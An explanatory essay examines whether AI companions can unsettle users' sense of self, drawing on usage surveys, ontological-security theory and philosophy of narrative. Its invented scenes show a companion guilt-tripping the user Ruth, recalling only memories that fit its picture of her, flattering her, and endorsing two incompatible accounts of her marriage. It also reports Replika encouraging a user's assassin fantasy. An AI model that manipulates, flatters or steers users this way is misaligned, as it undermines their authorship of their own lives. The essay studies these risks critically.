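# Whether persuasive AI companions can destabilise users' sense of self

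## AI companions and what is meant by a sense of self

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Ruth, an invented example, is a piano teacher in her forties who talks to one nearly every night for six months. She chose its name and manner. It brings up things she told it weeks earlier, such as her divorce and the place at music college she gave up at nineteen to nurse her mother. Increasingly, it also interprets her character. It tells her that she puts others first and has never let herself want anything. Ruth finds this moving, and she soon describes herself the same way to her sister.

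Nothing has obviously gone wrong, since friends and therapists often offer people interpretations of themselves, and some are true. But Ruth's account of who she is could go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. It could become unstable, losing its coherence or continuity and changing with the topic of her last conversation. She would then lose some of what sociologists call ontological security, a person's confidence that they are a continuous self in a dependable world. The companion could also redirect her account, so that it stays coherent but she no longer controls it. Or the account could become rigid, so that neither her sister nor her own experience can change it. The question is whether long relationships with persuasive chatbots can cause any of these changes.

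### What counts as a companion

Some companies sell chatbots as companions. Replika, an app that dates from 2017, had over 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). Its users pick an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. OpenAI, by contrast, markets ChatGPT mainly as an assistant for practical tasks. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people, half of them Replika users and half ChatGPT users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They also interviewed 30 heavy users at length. They found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, so a product's marketing is a poor guide to how someone uses it. Because they recruited heavy users, their study cannot show how common such crossover is.

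*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides a person with companionship, whatever its designer intended. That seems right, because Ruth's situation would be much the same if her nightly confidant were a general assistant that her school had bought for lesson planning.

One feature of these systems that matters for users is the persona, the character that the chatbot plays. It includes a name, a personality, a way of talking and sometimes an invented past. The company, the user or both may write it. Michael Robb, a researcher at the US children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, noted in a presentation that Nomi lets users create several companions with custom backstories and personalities. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social or emotional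 purposes. In that poll, 16% had set personality traits and 55% had customised nothing, so most were talking to the character as the company supplied it.

Companion memory is the information from earlier conversations that a product stores and later supplies to the model again. Software around the model saves transcripts or short notes and adds some of them to the model's input when Ruth comes back, but the model itself does not usually learn anything about her from talking with her. So only some details of Ruth's life come up again, and a note such as "puts others first" can look exactly like a fact she supplied, even if the model came up with it. Robb's slides describe the effect of Nomi's long-term memory as an "illusion of a deepening relationship over time". "Illusion" may be too strong, since the stored details are real enough, but storing more of them is no evidence that the interpretations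 based on them are getting more accurate.

The companion is also always available. Ruth's sister goes to bed at eleven, has troubles of her own and sometimes changes the subject, but the companion does none of this. Users of both ChatGPT and Replika told Manoli and colleagues that they valued constant availability and what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance".

Tolerance can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's main report on the Rainie and Husser poll, found that 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. This is probably a poor estimate of how often it happens, and more likely too low than too high, because people who believe flattery don't recognise it as flattery. In the same report, 55% agreed that AI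 validates their feelings, which may be helpful or harmful depending on the feelings.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many US adults use AI companions range from 4% to 27%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what pollsters asked. The high figure is from an online poll that YouGov ran in May 2026. Rainie and Husser classed 27% of the 4,031 adult internet users polled as companion users because they had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes in the previous six months. These purposes included romantic chat and companionship when lonely, but also amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves. Only a fifth, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to it when lonely.

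Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* draws on the same survey and reports that about 20% of adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, about double the share of all adults. A much larger number of US adults chat with them for fun.

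It is harder to tell how many people are in a position like Ruth's. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 21% of the companion users it surveyed, or nearly 6% of adult internet users, had used AI to explore their identity and sense of self-worth. Of the companion users, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, but 59% would rather talk to friends or family and only 11% would rather talk to AI. They also mostly talk to general assistants. 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, for any purpose, and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters.

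The figures for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey of the same age group a few months later, found that 16% used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media had told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used it as a companion, and many seem to have interpreted this broadly. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 77% of US teenagers had used AI of any kind in their free time, which makes it hard to believe that 72% had already used it as a companion more than a year earlier.

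The widest and most recent survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that a third of them had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, the most common rating of the quality of that companionship was "medium". Those who used AI this way were lonelier than those who did not, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to the AI, the AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

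### Self-concept, self-concept clarity and self-narrative

"Sense of self" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three things that a companion might affect.

A person's self-concept is what they believe about their own traits, abilities and values. Ruth, for example, believes she is musical, loyal and rather lazy. Self-concept clarity is how clear, consistent and stable over time these beliefs are, whatever their content. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. Self-narrative is the story a person tells about who they have been, who they are and who they are becoming. The main event in Ruth's story is losing her place at music college, which for twenty years she has described as the moment her nerve failed.

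A person's self-concept, its clarity and their self-narrative can each change without the others. Only Ruth's self-concept has changed if, after six months, she thinks she is hard-working rather than lazy, is as sure of this as she was of the opposite, and tells the story of her life as before. Only its clarity is lost if she would describe herself the same way on an average day, but is sure on Monday that she is loyal, wonders by Thursday whether she is merely afraid of being alone, and can't say which she believes. Only her self-narrative has changed if she lists the same traits with the same confidence, but now describes the episode at nineteen as a sacrifice rather than a failure of nerve.

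In practice, these aspects of the sense of self will often change together. A woman who decides that she gave up music out of devotion will probably start to think of herself as devoted. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because self-concept clarity does not depend on whether a person's beliefs about herself are true or where they came from. A user could adopt the companion's whole picture of her and end up with more clarity than before. A researcher who measured only clarity would record an improvement, but whether it was one depends on things the score doesn't measure, such as whether the picture is accurate and whether the user could still change her mind about it.

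Research on human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software, has no settled definition of "self". *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers from the field, sorts their uses of the word into six overlapping groups. The most common, found in 59 papers, treats the self as a set of psychological needs and capabilities, such as a person's confidence that they can complete a task. The least common, found in 30, treats it as an evolving life story. Other groups include a person's social roles and the face they present to others. Two papers can therefore both report that AI affects the self when one team measured confidence at a reasoning task and the other read people's autobiographical writing. The review's counts are rough because many of the papers never defined the term, so the reviewers had to infer a meaning from the theories and measures used, and one reviewer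 assigned the final categories.

The review gives a good example of the resulting confusion. A college applicant reads an essay she wrote with AI help and objects that it "does not sound like me". She may mean that it makes her seem bolder than she wants to appear, that it turns her past into a career story she does not recognise, or that it focuses on prizes and leaves out what she cares about. Only the objection to the career story concerns her self-narrative.

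### Persuasion, manipulation and influence that nobody intends

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's mind by any means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning. Plenty of persuasion is harmless or beneficial.

Suppose Ruth believes she is lazy, and her AI companion points out that she taught thirty lessons a week throughout her divorce. If that is true, it is relevant evidence that Ruth can weigh for herself. Her self-concept may change as a result, but nobody has manipulated her. Now suppose Ruth mentions that her sister sees her quite differently, and the companion replies that it is hurt by how little Ruth trusts it. Ruth drops the subject. That reply is manipulative by any ordinary standard, because it worked by making her feel guilty and contained nothing relevant to whether her sister is right.

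The harder cases lie between these. Suppose the companion never sulks or states a falsehood, but brings up only memories that fit its picture of Ruth. She reasons well from what she is shown, like a juror who has heard only the prosecution. It seems fair to count this as subverting her reasoning, since she does not know that the selection is skewed. But someone who thinks manipulation requires trickery or pressure would disagree, and a test for lies and threats will not detect it.

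The definition of manipulation above concerns how Ruth's mind changes, so it can apply even if nobody at the company planned to manipulate her or has any view about what she should believe. Knox and colleagues list several ordinary causes of harmful traits in companions, including commercial incentives, training data that already expresses the trait, and optimisation for the wrong objective. Their example of the last is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Suppose the developer of Ruth's companion adjusts it to keep people talking, and users talk longer when it offers warm and confident readings of their character. The adjustments will then favour such readings, accurate or not, although no one chose them as a goal. Knox and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses, so this is a reason to look for the effect, not proof that it occurs.

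Giving users what they ask for does not protect them either. Knox and colleagues compare it to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Ruth may want to hear at midnight that the divorce was entirely her husband's fault, but also want, on the whole, to understand her own part in it. If she asks her companion every night to tell her it was his fault, and it does, it will push her account of the marriage towards blaming him.

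None of this shows that the change harmed Ruth. People revise their accounts of themselves after a divorce whether or not they use an AI companion, and Ruth would have changed somewhat in six months anyway. Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. For Ruth, that means asking how she would have come to see herself if she had spent those evenings some other way, or with a companion that presented its interpretations of her more tentatively.

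## Ontological security as a theory of the stable self

We need some idea of what normally keeps a person's sense of self stable to judge whether a change in Ruth's account of herself has harmed her. The theory of ontological security offers one. A psychiatrist devised it to describe very disturbed patients, a sociologist extended it to everyone, and scholars of international relations then applied it to states. Applying it to people who talk to chatbots has so far been supported by argument rather than tests.

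### Laing's patients

In *The Divided Self* (1960), the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing wrote that most people experience themselves as real, alive and whole, as separate from other people, and as the same person from one year to the next. He called this certainty, which people seldom notice, ontological security ("ontological" means "to do with being"). A person who has it may be miserable or full of doubt and still never question that they exist as a person.

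A person who lacks ontological security has to put their effort into staying in existence. Laing describes a young man in group therapy who had to break off an argument. The man explained that his opponent was arguing for the pleasure of winning, while he himself was arguing to preserve his existence.

Laing thought such people suffer from three kinds of dread. Engulfment is the dread that a relationship will swallow one's identity. Being loved, or even correctly understood, feels like being taken over, so the person protects himself by keeping away from others. Implosion is the dread that the world will rush in, like gas into a vacuum, and leave nothing of one's own. The person feels empty and longs to fill the emptiness, but he also fears filling it because he believes it is all there is of him. Petrification is the dread of turning into a thing, such as a stone or a robot, with no will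 or feelings. Laing also used the word for a defence against this dread, treating other people as things so that they can do one no harm.

One of Laing's patients, a twenty-eight-year-old chemist called James, complained that he had no self and was "only a response to other people". Laing was pleased at first that James could disagree with him, but then realised that James did so by secretly thinking of him as a robot that took in remarks and gave out interpretations. James could not be himself with someone he regarded as a person. This is only one case, but it suggests that a real machine might feel safe to some of the people whose sense of self is weakest.

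Mrs R. craved attention. Her parents had been too engrossed in each other to take much notice of her, and at seventeen she married the first man who did. Laing writes that when the army posted him abroad, she panicked rather than pined. She felt like somebody only while a person who mattered to her was paying attention, so his absence threatened her sense of existing and not just her happiness. Laing called this ontological dependency. His contrast between grief and panic gives an outward sign that could distinguish a user who misses a lost companion from one whose sense of self depended on it.

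Laing chose and interpreted these cases himself, and his patients were very different from the average chatbot user. He also believed that once someone has acquired basic security, ordinary life does not threaten it. If he was right, most users have little to fear from a companion, and the risk falls on a minority who were insecure before they started using it.

### Giddens on trust, routine and the story of a life

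The British sociologist Anthony Giddens applied the idea beyond the clinic. He thought everyone has to maintain their ontological security, mostly without noticing, and he traced it to infancy. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) he borrowed the concept of basic trust from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. A baby whose mother repeatedly leaves the room and comes back learns that she still loves it when it cannot see her, and so becomes able to bear her absence. Giddens argued that the child develops from this a confidence that people and things are reliable and a sense of being one continuous person.

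Adults maintain that confidence through routine. Giddens (1991), in *Modernity and Self-Identity*, describes a "protective cocoon" that lets people bracket the many things that could go wrong, which means ignoring them in practice without having disproved them. Carrigan, in *No of course the roof won't cave in*, quotes Giddens's example of a driver who passes a serious accident, slows down for a few miles and then speeds up again. The road was equally dangerous throughout, but for those few miles the driver couldn't put the danger out of mind. Ruth, similarly, can't prove that her friends like her or that she will have pupils next year, but she still makes her coffee and goes to work.

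For evidence, Giddens points to experiments in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people break small conventions of everyday talk. The people they spoke to became puzzled, hurt and hostile. These reactions show that people rely on ordinary conventions more than they realise. They are weaker evidence about the self, since someone can be upset by a strange conversation and still know who they are.

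Giddens also linked security to biography. Most people once got their identity from family, village and religion. In modern societies, he argued, people have to work out who they are for themselves among competing experts and ways of life, so each person's identity depends on keeping a particular story going. Giddens describes such stories as "coherent, yet continuously revised". On his view, a woman who rethinks her divorce at forty-five is doing what a secure person does, and being unable to rethink it would be more worrying.

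His account of modern intimacy is also relevant to companions. He uses the term "pure relationship" for one that exists only for what it gives the people in it. No duty or kinship holds it together, so trust has to come from mutual disclosure. A companion seems to offer an easy version of this. Ruth tells it about her marriage, and it may tell her about an invented past, but only she has anything to lose by disclosing. It is an open question whether trust that grows this way can support a person as trust between people does.

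### Why states, and people, keep harmful routines

Scholars of international relations began using the idea around the turn of the century because it seemed to explain conduct that looks irrational if people and states want only safety and wealth. Catarina Kinnvall argued in *Globalization and Religious Nationalism* (2004) that globalisation leaves people unsure of who they are, and that they respond by drawing closer to groups that reaffirm their identity, above all religious and national ones. If insecure people seek reaffirmation, some will presumably find it in a chatbot. So if a survey found that companion users were less sure of themselves than other people, their insecurity might have led them to use companions rather than resulted from it.

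Brent Steele argued in a 2008 book that states try to live up to the story they tell about themselves, even when this makes them less physically safe, because failing to do so brings shame. Jennifer Mitzen argued that stability comes from relationships. If Steele's emphasis is right, Ruth's stability depends mostly on her own long-standing story and a companion has little effect on it, whereas on Mitzen's account it matters a great deal whom she talks to every night.

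Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, tried to explain why some conflicts last for decades although neither side wants to conquer the other. The usual explanation is that each state arms because it cannot be sure of the other's intentions. Mitzen suggested that the certainty of having a familiar enemy may also keep a conflict going.

Her argument starts with individuals. To act, people need to know roughly what will follow from what they do. Without that knowledge they cannot pursue their aims, and since their aims are part of who they are, they also begin to lose their sense of self. Routines solve this problem by settling most questions in advance. Many routines involve other people who respond predictably, so people become attached to those relationships and to the version of themselves that the relationships support, whatever that version is like.

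Mitzen gives the example of a battered wife who resists social workers' efforts to get her to leave. One possible explanation, she says, is that as a wife the woman at least knows who she is and how to behave. Mitzen is right to call this only a possibility, since a woman in that position may also stay because she has no money or because leaving is dangerous. Similarly, someone who keeps using an AI companion that upsets them may be protecting an identity, or may just be lonely.

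Her gentler example is an aspiring actor who waits tables. He takes classes and goes to auditions, but everyone he deals with treats him as a waiter. After ten years he has become attached to being one, because that is the identity his daily life sustains. Nobody deceived him or pressed him to give up acting. If the theory is right about him, a companion could change a person in much the same way, just by responding every evening to one version of them and not to another.

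A person with what Mitzen calls healthy basic trust can step back from a routine and criticise it. If a friend breaks a promise, she can accept what happened and change the friendship, because she trusts that new routines will replace old ones. A person with rigid basic trust treats the routine as an end in itself. Any disruption feels like a threat to the self, so she clings to the routine harder, and the more aware she becomes of needing it, the more anxious she gets. Disruption alone therefore does not make someone ontologically insecure. Ruth might lose her companion, be sad for a week and then form a new routine, such as playing the cello.

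Mitzen supports this with experiments from social psychology. In some, people who had just been reminded of their own death became more attached to their group and more inclined to stereotype others. Such results make it plausible that anxiety drives people towards familiar identities, but they don't show that anyone stays in a harmful relationship for that reason. Mitzen says that her historical cases, the Cold War and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, illustrate her assumption rather than test it.

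### The argument applied to AI companions

Mitzen had to defend extending ontological security from people to states, which have no infancy and no inner life. Applying the theory to individual people avoids that difficulty but raises another, because the other party in the relationship is a machine.

1. A self-narrative stays stable only if the person has dependable routines and others who confirm it.
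2. An AI companion can become one of those others.
3. A company runs the companion, and can change it, steer what it says or shut it down.
4. So a user's ontological security can come to rest on something that a company controls.

The claim about routines and confirmation is partly a matter of definition. Zarakol, in *States and Ontological Security*, for instance, defines ontological security as coming from a consistent sense of self that others affirm. But whether people's stories about themselves become incoherent without such support is an empirical question. The answer probably varies, since hermits and long-distance sailors seem to keep a coherent sense of self for months without it.

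Whether a companion can confirm a user's self-narrative is also an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), participants said that talking to a companion had affirmed or sharpened their sense of who they were. One said it helped them put into words how they felt about identity and ethics. Another had become more confident but could not say whether this came from working through problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". These accounts do not show that a user's self-narrative would suffer without the companion.

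*Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that a chatbot can stand in for another person in shaping someone's story. It does this by responding to some points and not others, asking questions and offering interpretations, though the exchange lacks much of what happens when two people talk face to face. The argument seems right but incomplete. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) alternated between treating their AI as a partner and as "just a machine", and praise from a chatbot may not count for much if the user suspects it is following a script. Mrs R. wanted to matter to someone, and it is unclear whether a person like her could go on believing that she mattered to a chatbot.

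The premise about company control is the best supported. Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* points out that a third party owns the friend or partner, and that Luka, which makes Replika, upset users with updates that changed the chatbot's personality. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) also mentions users' distress when companies removed affectionate behaviour or charged for it. Human partners change and leave too, as Ruth's husband did, but no outside company can rewrite their personalities overnight or change thousands of them at once.

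Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a user's security *can* come to depend on a companion. For that to happen, the companion must provide much of the user's sense of who they are. Ruth also gets that sense from her sister, her job and her thirty lessons a week. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll, most companion users said they would rather talk to friends or family than to AI, which suggests that most of them depend on a companion only modestly. The argument is strongest for someone who has few other people and talks to the companion about everything.

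No published study appears to have tested the theory on people who use AI companions. The similar-sounding "ontological uncertainty" in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* refers to users' doubt about whether the AI is conscious or really cares, not doubt about themselves. Applying the theory to these users is therefore an inference, and the evidence for the theory itself consists of case histories, experiments on related matters and historical illustration. The inference gives a reason to look for an effect and suggests what it would look like, but does not show whether it occurs or how often.

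### Five hard cases

People's stories about themselves also change dramatically for ordinary reasons, often under someone else's influence. An account of harm would be useless if it classed all such changes as harmful, so it helps to test the theory on some of them.

Like an AI companion, a therapist listens regularly and attentively and interprets the person's life. Mrs D., a forty-year-old patient of Laing's, said that her parents had never given her any way of knowing who she was, and she wanted him to show her the path to follow. He refused, and she hated him for it. An agreeable companion would quite likely have given her a path straight away, but Laing held that a therapist's concern must let the patient be. Therapy may leave someone less sure of who they are for months, and this can be worth it if they then rebuild their sense of self themselves. An unstable self-narrative is therefore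 not always harmful, at least for a while.

Religious conversion can be faster and more complete. A man who once called his twenties the best years of his life now calls them years of sin. His story has changed entirely and may be more coherent than before. Giddens distinguishes faith, which rests on trust and involves some risk, from submission to an authority the believer considers all-knowing. He allows that even fundamentalists can have faith in this sense. A convert who prays, doubts and reaches his own view of his past has changed his story himself. If his pastor decides what every episode of his life meant, the pastor has redirected it. If nothing that happens to him could count against the new story, it has become rigid, whether he or the pastor shaped it.

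Coming out is a serious problem for anyone who equates stability with health. Suppose a thirty-year-old man has let his family believe that he is straight and has half believed it himself. His routines are dependable and everyone around him confirms the story, just as everyone confirms that Mitzen's waiter is a waiter. When he tells them he is gay, several of them stop confirming anything, and for a year he hardly knows how to talk about his past. His old self-narrative was more stable than his new one, but it was largely other people's account of him.

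A new marriage changes people more subtly. Within a year or two, a wife may describe herself as outdoorsy, say "we" where she used to say "I", and remember her single life as lonelier than it seemed at the time. Her husband has influenced all of this, but she has influenced him too, he answers back for reasons of his own, and her old friends still tease her about how much she used to hate camping. Other people help shape everyone's life story, so some influence from them cannot be enough to make a narrative redirected.

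In a controlling marriage, a husband might tell his wife every day that she is forgetful and hopeless with money, and find reasons why she should not see her friends. If he is consistent, she may adopt his view of her and come to see herself in a clear and steady way. If he is inconsistent, the result may be closer to the childhood of Mrs D., whose parents' approval was so unpredictable that she could never work out what they wanted her to be. The same kind of relationship can therefore redirect a person's self-narrative or make it unstable, depending on how consistent the controlling person is.

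The controlled wife has lost most of her authorship, the degree to which a person, rather than another party, decides how to interpret their own life. (Philosophers call giving another's account this authority "narrative deference".) A person can have authorship even over ideas that came from someone else. Ruth got "puts others first" from her companion, and can still be the author of her story if she can compare that idea with what she remembers, ask her sister about it and reject it. The controlled wife could in principle do the same, but her husband has made this difficult and has removed the people she would ask.

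These cases also show that one question can't detect all three outcomes. Asking Ruth for her story in March and again in June may show that it has become unstable. The same test would miss a redirected story, because the controlled wife would give the same answers both times. Detecting redirection requires finding out where her interpretations came from and what happens when she disputes them. Testing whether a story is rigid requires offering the person good evidence against it and seeing whether she can use it.

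These outcomes can also combine or follow one another. Giddens describes two opposite failures. The compulsive traditionalist reacts to every situation from a fixed set of commitments, while the conformist becomes whatever each new group expects. He thinks the security of both is weakly founded. If so, a rigid self-narrative may look strong until something breaks it, and then suddenly become unstable.

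An agreeable companion may make users more rigid in how they interpret their lives without taking away their authorship. When Ruth asks hers every night to blame her husband for the divorce, the interpretation is her own and nobody imposed it, but she may lose the habit of considering any other. A company's promise to respect users' own accounts of their lives would not prevent this, and might encourage it.

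### What the critics object to

The coming-out case anticipates the most common complaint about the theory, that it favours stability over growth. Browning and Joenniemi, in *Ontological Security, Self-Articulation and the Securitization of Identity*, argue that scholars of international relations have treated change as something disturbing that actors naturally avoid. They think scholars do this because they confuse the self with its identities. Someone's identity as a musician or a wife is one way she finds her place in the world, and defending it too hard can make her less secure. They also observe that Mitzen's analysis is really about insecurity, because it deals with actors whose trust is rigid.

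Much of this is a criticism of how people have used the theory. Browning and Joenniemi grant that Mitzen and Steele follow Giddens fairly closely when they define their terms, and Giddens had already called blind commitment to routine a sign of neurosis. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, accept that research on the subject seems to have reached an impasse. They reply that the theory looks conservative because early work relied so heavily on one reading of Giddens, and that anxiety can also make change possible. Browning and Joenniemi propose defining ontological security as the capacity to cope with uncertainty and change. This definition is better for studying companions because the question is then whether Ruth can still revise her story and carry on, not whether she tells the same story she told in January.

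A deeper objection is that the self may not be something that can or should be secured. The political theorist Chris Rossdale has argued that treating a secure self as a basic need closes off the possibility of living without one, which some people, including political activists, deliberately attempt. Browning and Joenniemi add that identities are always in the making, so trying to freeze one cannot provide the promised stability. A developer who took "protect the user's sense of self" as a design goal might build a companion that shields people's stories from every challenge and so makes them rigid. Using the capacity to revise as the standard avoids this problem, but only for those who agree that a person needs some continuity in order to revise anything, a claim for which Rossdale would probably want an argument.

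Richard Ned Lebow, another scholar of international relations, doubts that people have a single consistent identity. He argues that they have several, which often conflict, and this is plainly true of most people. Ruth, for example, is strict with her pupils, childish with her sister and confessional with her companion. Giddens's theory allows for this, since he thinks a person may draw strength from being at home in many settings. The trouble he describes begins when no story connects a person's identities. Lebow's point is still a reason for researchers not to count every inconsistency in what a user says about herself as evidence of damage.

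The theory is also hard to falsify because it can accommodate opposite outcomes. If Ruth clings to a companion that makes her unhappy, the theory can attribute this to her attachment to a routine, and if she deletes it without a second thought, to healthy basic trust. Mitzen acknowledges part of the problem. She describes the need for ontological security as a constant, so it cannot explain why actors behave differently, and she thinks the point of positing such needs is to reveal how things stay the same. On her account, people differ in whether they hold their routines rigidly or flexibly.

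Researchers could use that variation to test the theory. Before an update changes the companion, they would measure how rigidly users keep to their nightly conversations and how many other people confirm their view of themselves. The theory predicts that after the update, rigid users with few such people in their lives will become confused about who they are, as well as missing the companion. It also predicts that they will be more confused than equally devoted players of a video game that shuts down, since a game does not usually tell people what they are like. If both groups were equally confused, the loss of a favourite pastime would explain the result and the theory would add nothing.

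## How a companion could reshape a person's account of themselves

Philosophers have proposed several mechanisms by which someone like Ruth could lose her ontological security over a few hundred conversations with a chatbot. They support these mechanisms with arguments and imagined cases more than with data, but each mechanism implies something about what should happen to users, and some imply opposite outcomes.

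### Stories that form in conversation

People seldom come to a conversation with a finished account of themselves. Ruth, for example, might decide whether she was patient or a pushover only while telling her sister about a bad day at work. Osler calls this co-construction in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), because the listener's responses help form the story. In *Narrative Railroading* (2024), Osler follows the philosopher Peter Goldie in dividing storytelling into selecting events, connecting them, and colouring them with feeling and judgement. A listener can influence all three.

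Suppose Ruth tells her companion one night that a pupil's mother complained about her unfairly, that she apologised anyway, and that she then went for a swim. The companion replies, "You apologised to keep the peace. Has that always been your job?" Ruth thinks of her marriage and writes, "I suppose it has," and neither of them mentions the swim again.

Nothing in the companion's reply was false, but it focused on the apology, led her to connect it with her marriage and made the whole thing seem sad. If the companion had asked about the swim instead, she might have told a story about a woman who looks after herself.

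Human listeners influence stories in the same way, but they also correct them. Osler's sister would confirm that Osler is a bossy older sibling and doubt that she is a quiet one. Ruth's sister might remember her refusing to speak to a neighbour for a year, which contradicts the idea that Ruth keeps the peace. A companion knows only what the user chooses to share, and it can't watch her or ask anyone else about her, so it is badly placed to correct self-deception. Muriel Leuenberger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, lists this among the risks in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), an article on companions and identity that she summarises on the blog Justice Everywhere.

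Human listeners are not always better than AI companions. Osler mentions families that keep retelling a child's mistakes until the adult can hardly outgrow them. But most people have several listeners who disagree with one another, and this probably protects them better than the wisdom of any one listener.

Co-construction alone would redirect Ruth's story slightly, towards whatever the companion tends to ask about. Researchers could test this by having some companions ask users about their apologies and others ask about their swims, then having the users describe themselves to a stranger a month later. If the two groups gave similar descriptions, the companion's influence would not extend beyond the chat, where users may just be adapting to their audience.

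### Deferring to a listener who seems objective

A listener has more power over a person's account of themselves when that person stops disputing the listener's version. *Narrative deference* (Byrne, 2024) discusses this in ill people, not chatbot users. An ill person may accept her parents' account of her life because it keeps her story coherent or attractive, her doctor's because it makes sense of something overwhelming, or her partner's because arguing would put the relationship at risk. People can therefore defer without first deciding that the other person knows best. Deferring has these benefits, but in Byrne's view it also leaves their most fundamental sense of self vulnerable.

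Osler concedes that a chatbot, unlike a parent or partner, was not present for the user's past, so it cannot supply events that the user has forgotten through illness or trauma. But it may seem authoritative, because users talk to it as they would to a person and also trust it as an impartial technology that has absorbed far more information than they have.

Ruth writes to her AI companion, "I lost my nerve at nineteen." The companion replies, "From everything you've shared, I don't see fear. I see someone who gave up her own life for her mother." Ruth remembers standing outside a practice room, too scared to go in, but she answers, "You're probably right. You can see the whole picture."

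In fact, the companion has only her messages to go on, while she has the memory itself. Its interpretation also matches an old expectation of daughters. Osler warns that chatbots pick up stereotypes from training data, and that users may miss them because the answers sound like impartial analysis. She fears this could steadily nudge people from marginalised groups towards the stories that the dominant culture expects of them.

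Still, the companion could be right about Ruth, and she could accept its suggestion without giving up authorship of her account of herself. She would be deferring to the companion if she accepted the suggestion only because the companion made it.

If users defer to a companion's interpretations, their account of themselves should change direction but stay coherent, and it may even feel clearer than the old one. Unflattering interpretations are the hard cases for this hypothesis. Users who readily accept that they are devoted but reject the suggestion that they are controlling are choosing the interpretations they like, not deferring. If Osler is right that users defer because chatbots seem objective, those who consider chatbots impartial should defer most. If they defer no more than others, the motives Byrne describes might explain the deference better. Ruth, for example, may be agreeing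 just to keep the evening pleasant.

### A listener who confirms every story

Osler's other worry is almost the reverse, that users may have too much control. Because chatbots tend to agree with users, a user can get one to endorse nearly any story by wording her messages carefully and leaving things out. Its reply then seems like a second opinion, though it only repeats her own. Osler's most serious example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose Replika companion encouraged his belief that he was a trained assassin.

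Osler objects to self-narratives that stray too far from the facts, such as that of a cruel person who sees himself as self-sacrificing. But she doubts that a fully accurate self-narrative is possible or even desirable.

Ruth tells her AI companion that her former husband "never once asked about my day." The companion replies, "That sounds so lonely. You deserved someone who was curious about you." It can't bring up the winter when he drove her to the hospital every evening to see her mother, because she hasn't mentioned it. A week later, after some wine, she writes, "Honestly, I was impossible to live with," and the companion replies, "It takes real courage to see that."

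By agreeing each time, the companion has now confirmed two incompatible accounts of Ruth's marriage. The effect of constant agreement should therefore depend on how settled a user's story already is. A user with a settled story will hear it repeated until it becomes rigid, while a user whose story changes with her mood will find nothing in the conversation to hold it steady, and it may become more unstable. Companion memory complicates this a little, since a stored note that Ruth's husband is selfish could pull her back to her first account.

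The prediction about rigidity is easier to test. Researchers could give some people an agreeable companion and others one that sometimes disagrees, then some weeks later show each person good evidence against something they believe about themselves. If the groups took the evidence equally seriously, agreement would be less dangerous than Osler supposes.

Osler worries that a companion will only agree with its user, and that the user will defer to it. The two problems can combine over time, even though a companion that only agrees seems to give the user nothing to defer to. A user might suggest in January that she has always been the responsible one. If the companion repeats the idea in March, better worded and with examples, she might think it reached that conclusion independently.

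### Losing confidence in one's own account

Some listeners contradict the speaker in a way that undermines her. Regina Fabry, a philosopher who studies how people tell their life stories in conversation, calls this narrative gaslighting. As Osler explains Fabry's account, the listener may challenge what the speaker remembers, how she interprets it, or whether she is using a concept correctly, for instance by insisting that what she calls neglect was not neglect. The speaker comes to doubt that she can make sense of her own life.

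A companion could do something similar by accident. Suppose Ruth writes that her teacher begged her to stay when she left college. The companion's stored note of an earlier conversation is garbled, so it replies, "Last month you said nobody tried to stop you. Could you be misremembering?" Ruth cannot recall what she said last month. She writes that she doesn't know, and that maybe she made the story up to feel better.

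Fabry regards gaslighting as malicious, which would exclude a garbled note. Other philosophers don't require intent. Kirk-Giannini remarks that their accounts may be easier to apply, since nobody has to establish what the speaker was trying to do. But some of these accounts focus on the victim's dilemma between rejecting what she hears and revising her own beliefs, and Kirk-Giannini points out that every ordinary contradiction creates that dilemma. Without some further condition, Ruth's sister would be gaslighting her whenever they disagreed about a childhood Christmas. A sensible condition for companions is that the user's doubt spreads beyond the disputed memory. Ruth may well be wrong about her teacher, but it would be worse if she stopped trusting her memory in general.

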